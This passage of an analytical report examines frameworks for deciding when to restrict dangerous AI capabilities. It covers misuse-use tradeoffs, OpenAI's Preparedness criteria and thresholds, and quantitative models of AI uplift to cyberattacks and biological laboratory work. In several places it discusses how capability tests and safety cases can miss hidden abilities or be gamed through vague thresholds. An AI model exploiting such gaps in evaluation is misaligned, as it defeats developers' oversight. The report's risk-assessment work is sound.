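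They conclude that a capability restriction is warranted when other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available.

### Weighing misuse against use

"Targeted" has a fairly exact meaning here. Let M be the total harm from misuse of a capability and U the total value of its legitimate use. A restriction prevents a share m of the harm and destroys a share u of the value. Anderljung and Hazell assess the Misuse-Use Tradeoff by multiplying two ratios:

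value ratio × targetedness ratio = (M / U) × (m / u).

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than damage when the product exceeds 1. (The paper's prose defines targetedness as the inverse of the ratio in its formula, but only the formula fits the paper's argument that a high ratio favours a restriction.) The rule p × e × L > C makes the same comparison, where p × L is the expected harm, e is the share of that harm prevented, and C is the value lost.

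A rough calculation shows how an inaccurate filter can do more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a phishing filter had the same error rates, and that 1,000 out of a million requests for help with emails came from phishers. The filter would block 260 phishing requests and 89,910 honest ones. If each phishing request led to $100 of harm and each honest one was worth 50 cents, the filter would prevent $26,000 of harm and destroy about $45,000 of value, a ratio of 0.58. It wouldn't be worth having, even though it is almost three times as likely to block a phisher as an honest user. The harm per phishing request would have to exceed about $173 to justify the filter.

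The ratio excludes the cost of building the restriction. Anderljung and Hazell argue separately that a very large harm justifies spending more on a precise safeguard, even for a technology whose benefits outweigh its misuse. They leave real estimates of the tradeoff to future research, so for now anyone who uses the formula has to judge most of the numbers themselves.

### Toxins, images and phishing

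Their three case studies show how much the answer depends on whether a precise restriction exists.

Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting toxin-prediction models because the harm could be severe and defenders can't protect every place where someone might release a poison. A developer could keep a drug-discovery model on its own servers, block any output above a set level of toxicity, let antidote researchers apply for access, and keep a log to help police trace an attacker. The researchers who produced the list of 40,000 toxins had built their model from public data and software, so a capable attacker could build another. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can do it is still worthwhile. This is true, but someone who can't train such a model may not be able to synthesise the toxin either, in which case the restriction mostly stops people who would have failed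 at the next step.

For harmful images, they doubt that filtering requests would work well. A filter might allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" but block a request that mentions the breaststroke. They expect such filters to block more harmless requests than harmful ones. They prefer measures that keep the model useful and help others act later, such as invisible watermarks that let social media platforms recognise AI-generated images. They think developers should release image models widely only once good detection tools exist.

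The case for blocking an AI capability is weakest for spear phishing. A phishing message can look just like a marketing email, and a determined attacker could retrain a model to write one anyway. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective defence may be software that scans incoming mail, which can work whether or not an AI wrote the message. They still want developers to log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

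This last recommendation is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of their conditions, since they think another intervention may work better. In practice, they treat the conditions as considerations that strengthen or weaken the case. A low-burden measure such as logging needs much less support from the conditions than a refusal or a withheld release.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

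Goldstein and Sastry address the likelihood of misuse and offer no rule for when to restrict. Their framework has three stages, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the model do it at all? | Experts, or other AI models, try to make it happen | A failure may mean that they didn't try hard enough |
| Performance | How well, reliably and cheaply? | Written tests, experiments with people, cost comparisons | Real attackers may do better or worse |
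| Observed use | Do people do it in practice? | Monitoring by developers, journalism, incident databases | Attackers hide what they do |

A dangerous capability can be plausible without being fully demonstrated. For example, a model that can design new harmless chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. Testers can also train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task. If the trained copy still can't do it, the ordinary version probably can't either.

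Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing the safety margin for undiscovered ability on how much similar models have improved after their initial training. Suppose a score of 60% on some test marks the danger level, and better tools and further training have typically added 15 points to such models' scores. A developer would then treat a score of 45% as a sign of plausible danger. The margin's reliability depends on the record of past improvements, and a new technique could add more than any earlier one did.

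The choice of tester matters too. A developer's employees know best how to get results out of its model, but they may lack expertise in the threat and have reasons to play down what they find. Outside contractors are more independent, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from disclosing what they find. Goldstein and Sastry therefore raise the possibility of a third party, such as a government institute, overseeing the tests.

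Performance evidence is easiest to get for the less dangerous misuses. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators to test whether someone could fake public opinion with a language model. Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only a few percent less often than to the human-written ones. Researchers can't run an equivalent experiment with a pathogen, and they shouldn't give a propaganda agency a new model to see what it does. For the most serious harms, testers have to rely on substitutes such as written exams. These are flawed because the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may score well by picking the longest answer, which tends to be the right one.

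To learn from observed use, an investigator needs to know what people did with the model, who they were and how often they did it. Such evidence can correct bad guesses. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would use published encryption code to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. But known cases may differ systematically from hidden ones, and a new model may attract people who had no use for the previous one.

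None of the stages helps with a misuse that nobody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI system that uses a synthetic voice and a radio to intrude on air traffic channels, causing accidents. Nobody will test whether pilots would believe the voice unless someone first asks whether a model could do this.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI decides in two steps. It first chooses which kinds of risk to follow most closely, and it then sets capability thresholds for each. To qualify for the closest attention, a risk must be:

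1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from a frontier AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm meets the framework's definition of severe, such as thousands of deaths.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost.
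5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

In 2025, three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A "Critical" capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development. In biology, helping a novice make a known threat counts as High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one counts as Critical.

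An outcome can be "net new" even if some actors could already achieve it. A state laboratory could make a known pathogen in 2021, but the criterion still covers a novice making one because it includes the phrase "by that threat actor." Its reference to cost similarly covers attacks that become cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends more on the assessor's tools than on the danger. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it placed both in a secondary group for further research, partly because of the physical barriers and partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company can sensibly decline to set a threshold it can't test, but we can infer little from that decision about whether the capability is safe. OpenAI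 still builds its models to refuse high-risk requests about nuclear weapons.

The 2025 framework also dropped persuasion, on the grounds that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing, noting that the previous version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, and arguing that the need for wider solutions does not excuse the developer. The objection seems right about such an extreme capability, which might well cause severe harm. It seems weaker for ordinary political advertising written with AI, where the harm from any one message is small and others can answer it.

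In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra approaching the Critical cyber threshold. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reported that much of the document dated back to 2023. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI placed Astra at that level in a post that still linked to the April 2025 update.

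### What "uniquely" adds

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for its criteria, but developers' thresholds differ. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. Google DeepMind's covered models that could significantly help an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. Meta's most serious threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome.

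Suppose novices succeed at an attack 2% of the time without a model and 30% of the time with it. The model helps significantly, but whether it "uniquely" enables the attack depends on how strictly the word is read. A strict reading rules this out because some novices succeed without the model, while a looser reading allows it if nothing else would have raised the rate to 30%. The problem with the looser reading is that if two companies develop equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own is not unique.

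"Significantly" avoids this problem but doesn't specify an amount. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for help with cyberattacks was more specific, covering models that cut the attacker's overall costs by a factor of ten or more. This still needs interpretation, because the effect of a tenfold cut depends on the starting cost. A cut from $500,000 to $50,000 could bring an attack within reach of many more criminals, while a cut from $10 billion to $1 billion would matter only to a few states.

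### Three cases under the three tests

The differences are easier to see in particular attacks. Some entries below extend the published reasoning to cases not discussed in the original sources, and they assume a model with no safeguards of its own.

| | Anderljung and Hazell | Goldstein and Sastry | OpenAI's 2025 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing text | Don't block it; log suspicious requests and improve mail filters | Misuse is likely: models can write it, and criminals have discussed using them | Not tracked by itself, because each harm is small and criminals could already write phishing in 2021 |
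| Novice help with a pathogen | Restrict, if a filter can spare most researchers | Plausible; performance needs a comparison with other tools; an absence of known cases proves little | Tracked; High if the help is meaningful compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Attack on certified avionics | Restrict only if certification is insufficient and a narrow restriction exists | Unproven until the attack works on the certified product | One aircraft falls short of "severe"; a flaw shared by a fleet might not |

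Phishing is the most likely of the three misuses and the one that OpenAI's criteria most clearly leave out. The two results are compatible, because Goldstein and Sastry estimate how likely a misuse is, while OpenAI focuses most on catastrophes. But a developer that used only OpenAI's criteria would need another policy to address phishing, a harm that is probably happening every day. A model that not only wrote the message but also chose the victims, sent the emails and broke into their employers' networks could reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.

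All three tests support caution about the pathogen, though observed use adds almost nothing. The "net new" and "observed use" tests conflict, because an outcome that was impossible before the model has no record of past cases. Requiring observed use before restricting help with pathogens would delay the restriction until after the first attack. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

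Whether an attack on avionics could reach OpenAI's level of severity depends largely on how many aircraft share the flaw. Bringing down one airliner would fall well short, but bringing down ten at once could reach it. Anderljung and Hazell's conditions instead concern whether certification already prevents the attack and whether a restriction could be narrow enough. A general block on finding software flaws would also hinder the manufacturers who need to repair them. A refusal that covered only certain aircraft components, with exceptions for verified engineers, would do much less damage.

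### Whether thresholds should contain numbers

Almost every developer's threshold depends on a word such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, criticised the phrase "material uplift" as undefined. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

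The percentages measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. One of the review's authors also led the work that supplied its benchmark. A score of 18% therefore shows how far a policy falls short of one proposed standard. The complaint about "material uplift" does not depend on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a policy defines its terms.

Companies have good reasons to define a threshold in words rather than as a test score, because tests measure danger only indirectly and quickly become outdated. If a company set its biological threshold at 70% on a virology exam, a model that had memorised the answers would cross it without being dangerous. Another model might score 65% and be very good at troubleshooting failed laboratory work. Experts applying a verbal threshold can take both facts into account.

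OpenAI combines written criteria with numerical ones. It decides in advance which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders then considers the scores with any other evidence, and can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials. The group can therefore respond to a danger that the tests missed, but it can also explain away an unwelcome score.

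A more recent proposal shows how hard it is to find a number everyone can use. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

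OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity describes a model's general ability, so two models with the same figure could give an attacker very different amounts of help.

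Anderljung and Hazell offer another argument for vagueness. If the rules for detecting misuse are too precise, people can stay just inside them, which is why tax authorities don't publish exactly how they look for fraud. This makes sense for filters that catch users, but it does not apply well to capability thresholds. A threshold is supposed to constrain the developer who wrote it, so vague wording makes it easier for the developer to avoid that constraint.

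The main case against purely verbal thresholds is that a company with revenue at stake decides for itself whether help is "meaningful". Outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, and they can't easily tell when a new model has led it to reinterpret the word. The review found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. OpenAI's 2025 framework did at least list its changes.

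Legal duties make vague criteria a more pressing problem. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had misjudged "meaningful" help. California's law also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because a precise promise is easier to break. Regulators could remove some of that incentive by requiring every developer to publish a number, so that none gains from being vague.

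The best arrangement is probably a verbal threshold with a published number that triggers action. For example, a company could commit to treating a model as High if novices who use it complete the hardest step of a known biological attack at least 15 percentage points more often than novices with the tools available in 2021. Its experts could still judge a model dangerous below that figure, but to clear one at or above it, they would have to publish their reasons and have an outside body review them. The figure of 15 is arbitrary, and the right one would depend on how many people might attempt the attack and how much harm each success would do. But outsiders could dispute a published figure before the company knew which models it would affect.

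## Step-by-step estimates of AI help in cyberattacks

Researchers divide a cyberattack into steps, estimate what a model adds at each one, and work out the effect on the whole attack. They do this to connect test scores to real attacks, because a score alone does not show whether the model would change the outcome.

### Arguing that a model cannot help

A developer may want to release a model without special restrictions because it thinks the model can't help attackers enough to matter. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim, and the nuclear and railway industries already use them. The template's argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause unacceptable risk, so it has to hold even if someone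 removes all the model's safeguards.

The template sorts attackers into tiers:

| Tier | Skill | Budget and time for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | None | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
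| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3 to 10 years in security | Up to $1,000 |
| Moderately resourced state | Staff with every kind of expertise | $1 million to $10 million, several months |
| Well-resourced state | The same, with state infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion, years |

A seventh tier, the cybersecurity expert, comes between the practitioner and the states, but the template gives no budget for it.

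Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. The four lowest tiers have the same budget, so they differ mainly in skill, which a model may be able to supply. A practitioner who wants to match a state also needs at least a thousand times as much money, or a model that makes the work far cheaper.

The developer builds the argument in four stages:

1. It picks the easiest attacks that would cause unacceptable harm. In the template's example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.
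2. It chooses test tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are usually "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
3. It finds out how well people in each tier do on these tasks with only an internet search to help them.
4. It tests the model and shows that a non-expert who uses it still can't match an apprentice.

The developer needs experiments or expert opinion to show that someone who fails the tasks would also fail in a real attack. It also has to show that the testers kept improving the model's performance until further effort stopped helping. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. For example, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers didn't have.

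Starting with the easiest attacks saves work. Goemans and colleagues think a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. This is reasonable but not certain, because an expert may be able to fix a partly correct answer that a non-expert couldn't use.

Since 2024, it has become much harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks cyber skills. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level ones in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded in most attempts at expert-level tasks. AISI cautions that such tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps in sequence, so Mythos Preview's score doesn't prove that it could turn a non-expert into an expert attacker. But its developer can't use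 failure at these tasks as evidence of safety, and has to estimate how much the model's help would matter.

### Which step the model improves

As with the earlier attack chain, the answer depends on whether the model helps with the bottleneck step. Here is an abstract attack with four steps, and two models that each improve part of it:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
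| No model | 90% | 80% | 5% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 18% |

Model A helps with twice as many steps as model B, but it multiplies the chance of success by only 1.3, while model B multiplies it by 10. Once attackers have model B, further improvement at step 3 can at most double their chances, so evaluators have to look for the bottleneck again after each major release.

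In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers state which skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attacker is. It also suggests that they identify the bottlenecks where AI could provide meaningful uplift.

### Bottlenecks measured by cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the bottlenecks that make attacks costly. They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise. They propose tracking these costs with a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries. They chose seven types of attack for the basket after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI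 in cyberattacks.

To find the expensive phases of cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to review 13 very damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

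| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 18% | 5 |
| Four other phases together | 28% | 2 to 4 for each phase |

The averages hide large differences. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

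The most expensive phase of an attack may not be the one most likely to fail, since an expensive phase may work almost every time for anyone who can pay for it, and a cheap one may nearly always fail. An attack's total cost is the sum of its phases' costs, just as an attack-potential score is a sum of points, but its chance of success is the product of the phases' chances. If AI made it free to prepare the tools, the average attack would cost 36% less, a reduction by a factor of 1.6. Making the three most expensive phases free would reduce the cost by a factor of only 3.6.

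Meeting Google DeepMind's earlier threshold, a tenfold cut in an attacker's overall costs, would therefore require large savings in almost every phase. By September 2025 the company had replaced it with one based on additional expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues quote. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

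Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished tasks that targeted the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They allowed the model only 30 commands per task, so it might have solved more with a higher limit. The result is also weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do.

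### From steps to yearly harm

Neither the tiers nor the cost shares tell a decision-maker how much damage to expect. SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate this. An early study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), modelled criminals attacking large companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built nine scenarios, which range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on other governments. For each they calculated

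yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. The split distinguishes a model that attracts new attackers from one that lets existing attackers try more often.

The researchers first estimated each number for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve cybersecurity tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. The researchers combined the estimates by computer, drawing from the ranges at random many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

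Step-by-step estimates take so much work that human experts made them for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part had to make about 50 estimates each. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors was the main driver across scenarios. Expected harm rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

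Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead these attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall probably comes from the statistics. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate of damage runs from 2 to 198, with 10 most likely and an average of 40. If the estimate with AI runs from 8 to 16, with 12 most likely, the average is 12. The most likely damage has gone up, but the average has fallen by 70% because the new range leaves out the rare disasters. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so a fall in expected harm may be due more to their ranges than to AI.

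Human experts also expected much more harm than the simulated ones in the scenario that both assessed, sometimes more than ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing a step differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these three estimates are multiplied together, halving each one cuts the total to an eighth. The scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the harm.

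The human experts disagreed too, and their estimates of these quantities spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

### Why a tenfold gain may shrink or grow

Model B's tenfold gain assumes that step 4 still works half the time. This may be wrong. Without the model, only one attacker in twenty who reaches step 3 gets past it, and those who do are probably the most skilled. The model lets many others through, and they may struggle with what comes next. Suppose those who would have passed anyway still have a 50% chance at step 4, but the newcomers have only 10%. The whole attack then succeeds

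0.9 × 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 5%

of the time. The gain is a factor of 2.8 instead of 10.

Dependence between steps can also make an attack easier than it looks. If two steps each work against half of all targets, multiplying the two figures gives 25%, but if the same badly defended targets are vulnerable to both, the attack works against 50%. The attack-chain formula accounts for this because each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, but assessors have to re-estimate the later probabilities when an AI model changes who reaches those steps. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages.

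Retries can make an even bigger difference. An attacker who can try step 3 twenty times, with an independent 5% chance each time, gets past it 64% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 23% of the time without any model. With Model B, this attacker is almost certain to get past step 3, but the other steps limit the whole attack's success rate to 36%, only 1.6 times the rate without a model. If a failed attempt alerts the defender and ends the attack, the attacker gets one try and the gain is still tenfold. Assessors therefore need to know what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt.

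By the same arithmetic, cheaper attempts can matter more than better ones. Suppose an attacker can afford only one try at step 3, and a third model does the work no better than the attacker but at a twentieth of the cost. The attacker can then afford twenty tries, which raises the chance of success from 1.8% to 23%, a factor of 13. This is a larger gain than model B's, but a test of skill would show no uplift. Goemans and colleagues accept that a definition based on tiers needs to be extended to cover larger and more frequent attacks.

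Murray and colleagues do count attempts, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver of change in their results. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attempts would increase the risk of getting caught and that attackers would lack the infrastructure. These reasons seem plausible for criminals who need servers and accomplices, but less so where a failed attempt uses almost no resources and leaves no trace.

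Defenders will also respond. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Suppose model B appears, and three months later defenders cut the chance of success at step 3 from 50% to 10%. Over the first year, the attack succeeds 7.2% of the time on average, four times the original rate. If defenders need nine months, the average is 14.4%, eight times the original rate. The harm a model does can therefore depend as much on how quickly people repair their systems as on the model's skill.

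### Whether to estimate the steps at all

Some of these problems would disappear if experts estimated the total directly. A critic argued for this in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its method. Experts estimating the total can allow for a rush of new attackers when an attack becomes profitable, or for defenders who spend more as losses grow. The step-by-step model misses both effects because it treats its numbers as independent of one another.

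SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older studies in which splitting a question into parts produced better estimates. A single total also doesn't show where the harm comes from, so defenders can't tell which step to strengthen.

The critic's best point was that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the steps, and the method hides that disagreement. SaferAI thought the experts might instead be imagining different attacks when asked about the total. It hasn't yet tested which explanation is right, but it would like to collect both step and total estimates and use the totals to check the steps. That seems the best course, because a large gap between the two would suggest that the model has left something out.

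A disputed model can still produce useful results. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the chances of a reactor accident. Critics attacked the figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events. A cyber model might similarly identify the right step to worry about even if its overall estimate is badly wrong. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour when someone reinforces a weak point.

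Better evidence about the model would help with either approach. The critic doubted that benchmark scores are much use for judging the likely impact of Mythos Preview, and SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. It plans to add results from simulated networks and records of real incidents. Trials with people would measure uplift more directly, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that they can take months, while new models appear weekly. They suggest using past trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecasting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast crossed a set limit. They would most need a forecast for a model far more capable than any in the past trials, but forecasts for such a model would be the least reliable.

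*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research that explicitly estimates risk from frontier AI, and warned against adopting simplified scores too early. Publishing a range is therefore safer than publishing a single figure, especially when the estimate will be used to decide who gets access.

### What a restriction would prevent

To connect these estimates to the decision about access, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if the developer limits access, and can be higher than 1 for an open-weight model. Compared with public access, a restriction prevents a share of the added harm equal to 1 minus the factor. This share is the e in p × e × L > C.

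Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the harm from cybercrime without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a model would add 2% to this harm if everyone could use it, and a restricted tier has an exposure factor of 0.2. The restriction then prevents 80% of that added harm, which is $8 billion a year, with a range from $1.6 billion to $16 billion. The same calculation gives less than $0.3 billion if it starts from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound because they fall far short of estimated global losses.

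They describe their inputs as illustrative and say the evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work. Developers could supply some of this evidence by having testers pose as attackers under each access tier, attempt the bottleneck step, and record how often they get the help they need.

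## Measuring AI help with biological laboratory work

Biologists needed to tell a worrying laboratory technique from a usable weapon well before AI models could help with either. Synthetic biology was making it easier to design and build genetic material, and the US Defense Department wanted to know which advances deserved concern. It asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Earlier frameworks had usually concentrated on what a technology could do. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) set out four factors, which the last column here applies to an AI model that only produces designs:

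| Factor | What assessors consider | What a better design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy, cheap and mature the technique is | It may make the technique easier |
| Usability as a weapon | Production, delivery, number of casualties, predictability | Little, until someone makes and tests it |
| Requirements of actors | Expertise, resources, size of organisation | It may replace some expertise, but not a laboratory |
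| Potential for mitigation | Prevention, detection, tracing the attacker, medical response | Usually little |

The framework rates a design on paper separately from a weapon. A technique can be cheap and easy and still yield something that nobody could produce in quantity or deliver. Even a usable weapon is less worrying if very few people could make it, or if health authorities could contain the outbreak.

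The committee also looked for bottlenecks whose removal would change its ratings. According to War on the Rocks' *Synthetic Biology*, the committee's highest concerns included re-creating known pathogenic viruses. This work requires practised people as well as equipment, so a model that could substitute for that practice would remove a barrier the committee had relied on. Researchers can't determine from the framework whether a given model does this, so they have used written tests, planning exercises and, since 2025, trials in real laboratories.

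### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in 2026 that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but it suggests that people miss much of a model's knowledge when they have to ask for it.

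*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

Exam questions leave out much of what laboratory work involves. *LABBench2* (2026) rewrote an older biology test with more realistic tasks and open-ended answers, and every model's accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test, gave AI agents the records of real experiments and had them decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. A user who knows enough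 to give such hints may therefore get much more from the same model.

The results of *ABC-Bench* (2026) are less reassuring. Leading models matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and one older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Where a robot can do the work, a user's lack of manual skill is less of an obstacle.

### Planning exercises

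The early planning studies are out of date because they tested models far weaker than today's. In 2024, OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, and RAND, a US research institute, found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI.

In a more recent trial in 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In April 2026, to test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virus. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where an error would ruin the whole procedure.

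The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But the best protocol had two fatal errors, and Anthropic had decided that only an average below 1.8 would be notable. In an earlier trial, users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 users. Such reversals can easily occur in groups this small, and the Opus 4.5 users had an extra day.

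Reducing the number of fatal errors in a plan from seven to four helps only a reader who can find mistakes, because anyone who follows either plan blindly will fail. Suppose a trained biologist catches each error 70% of the time, independently of the others. The biologist's chance of catching all of them is about 8% with seven errors and 24% with four, a threefold gain. A beginner who catches each error 20% of the time has almost no chance with either plan.

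### The 2025 laboratory trial

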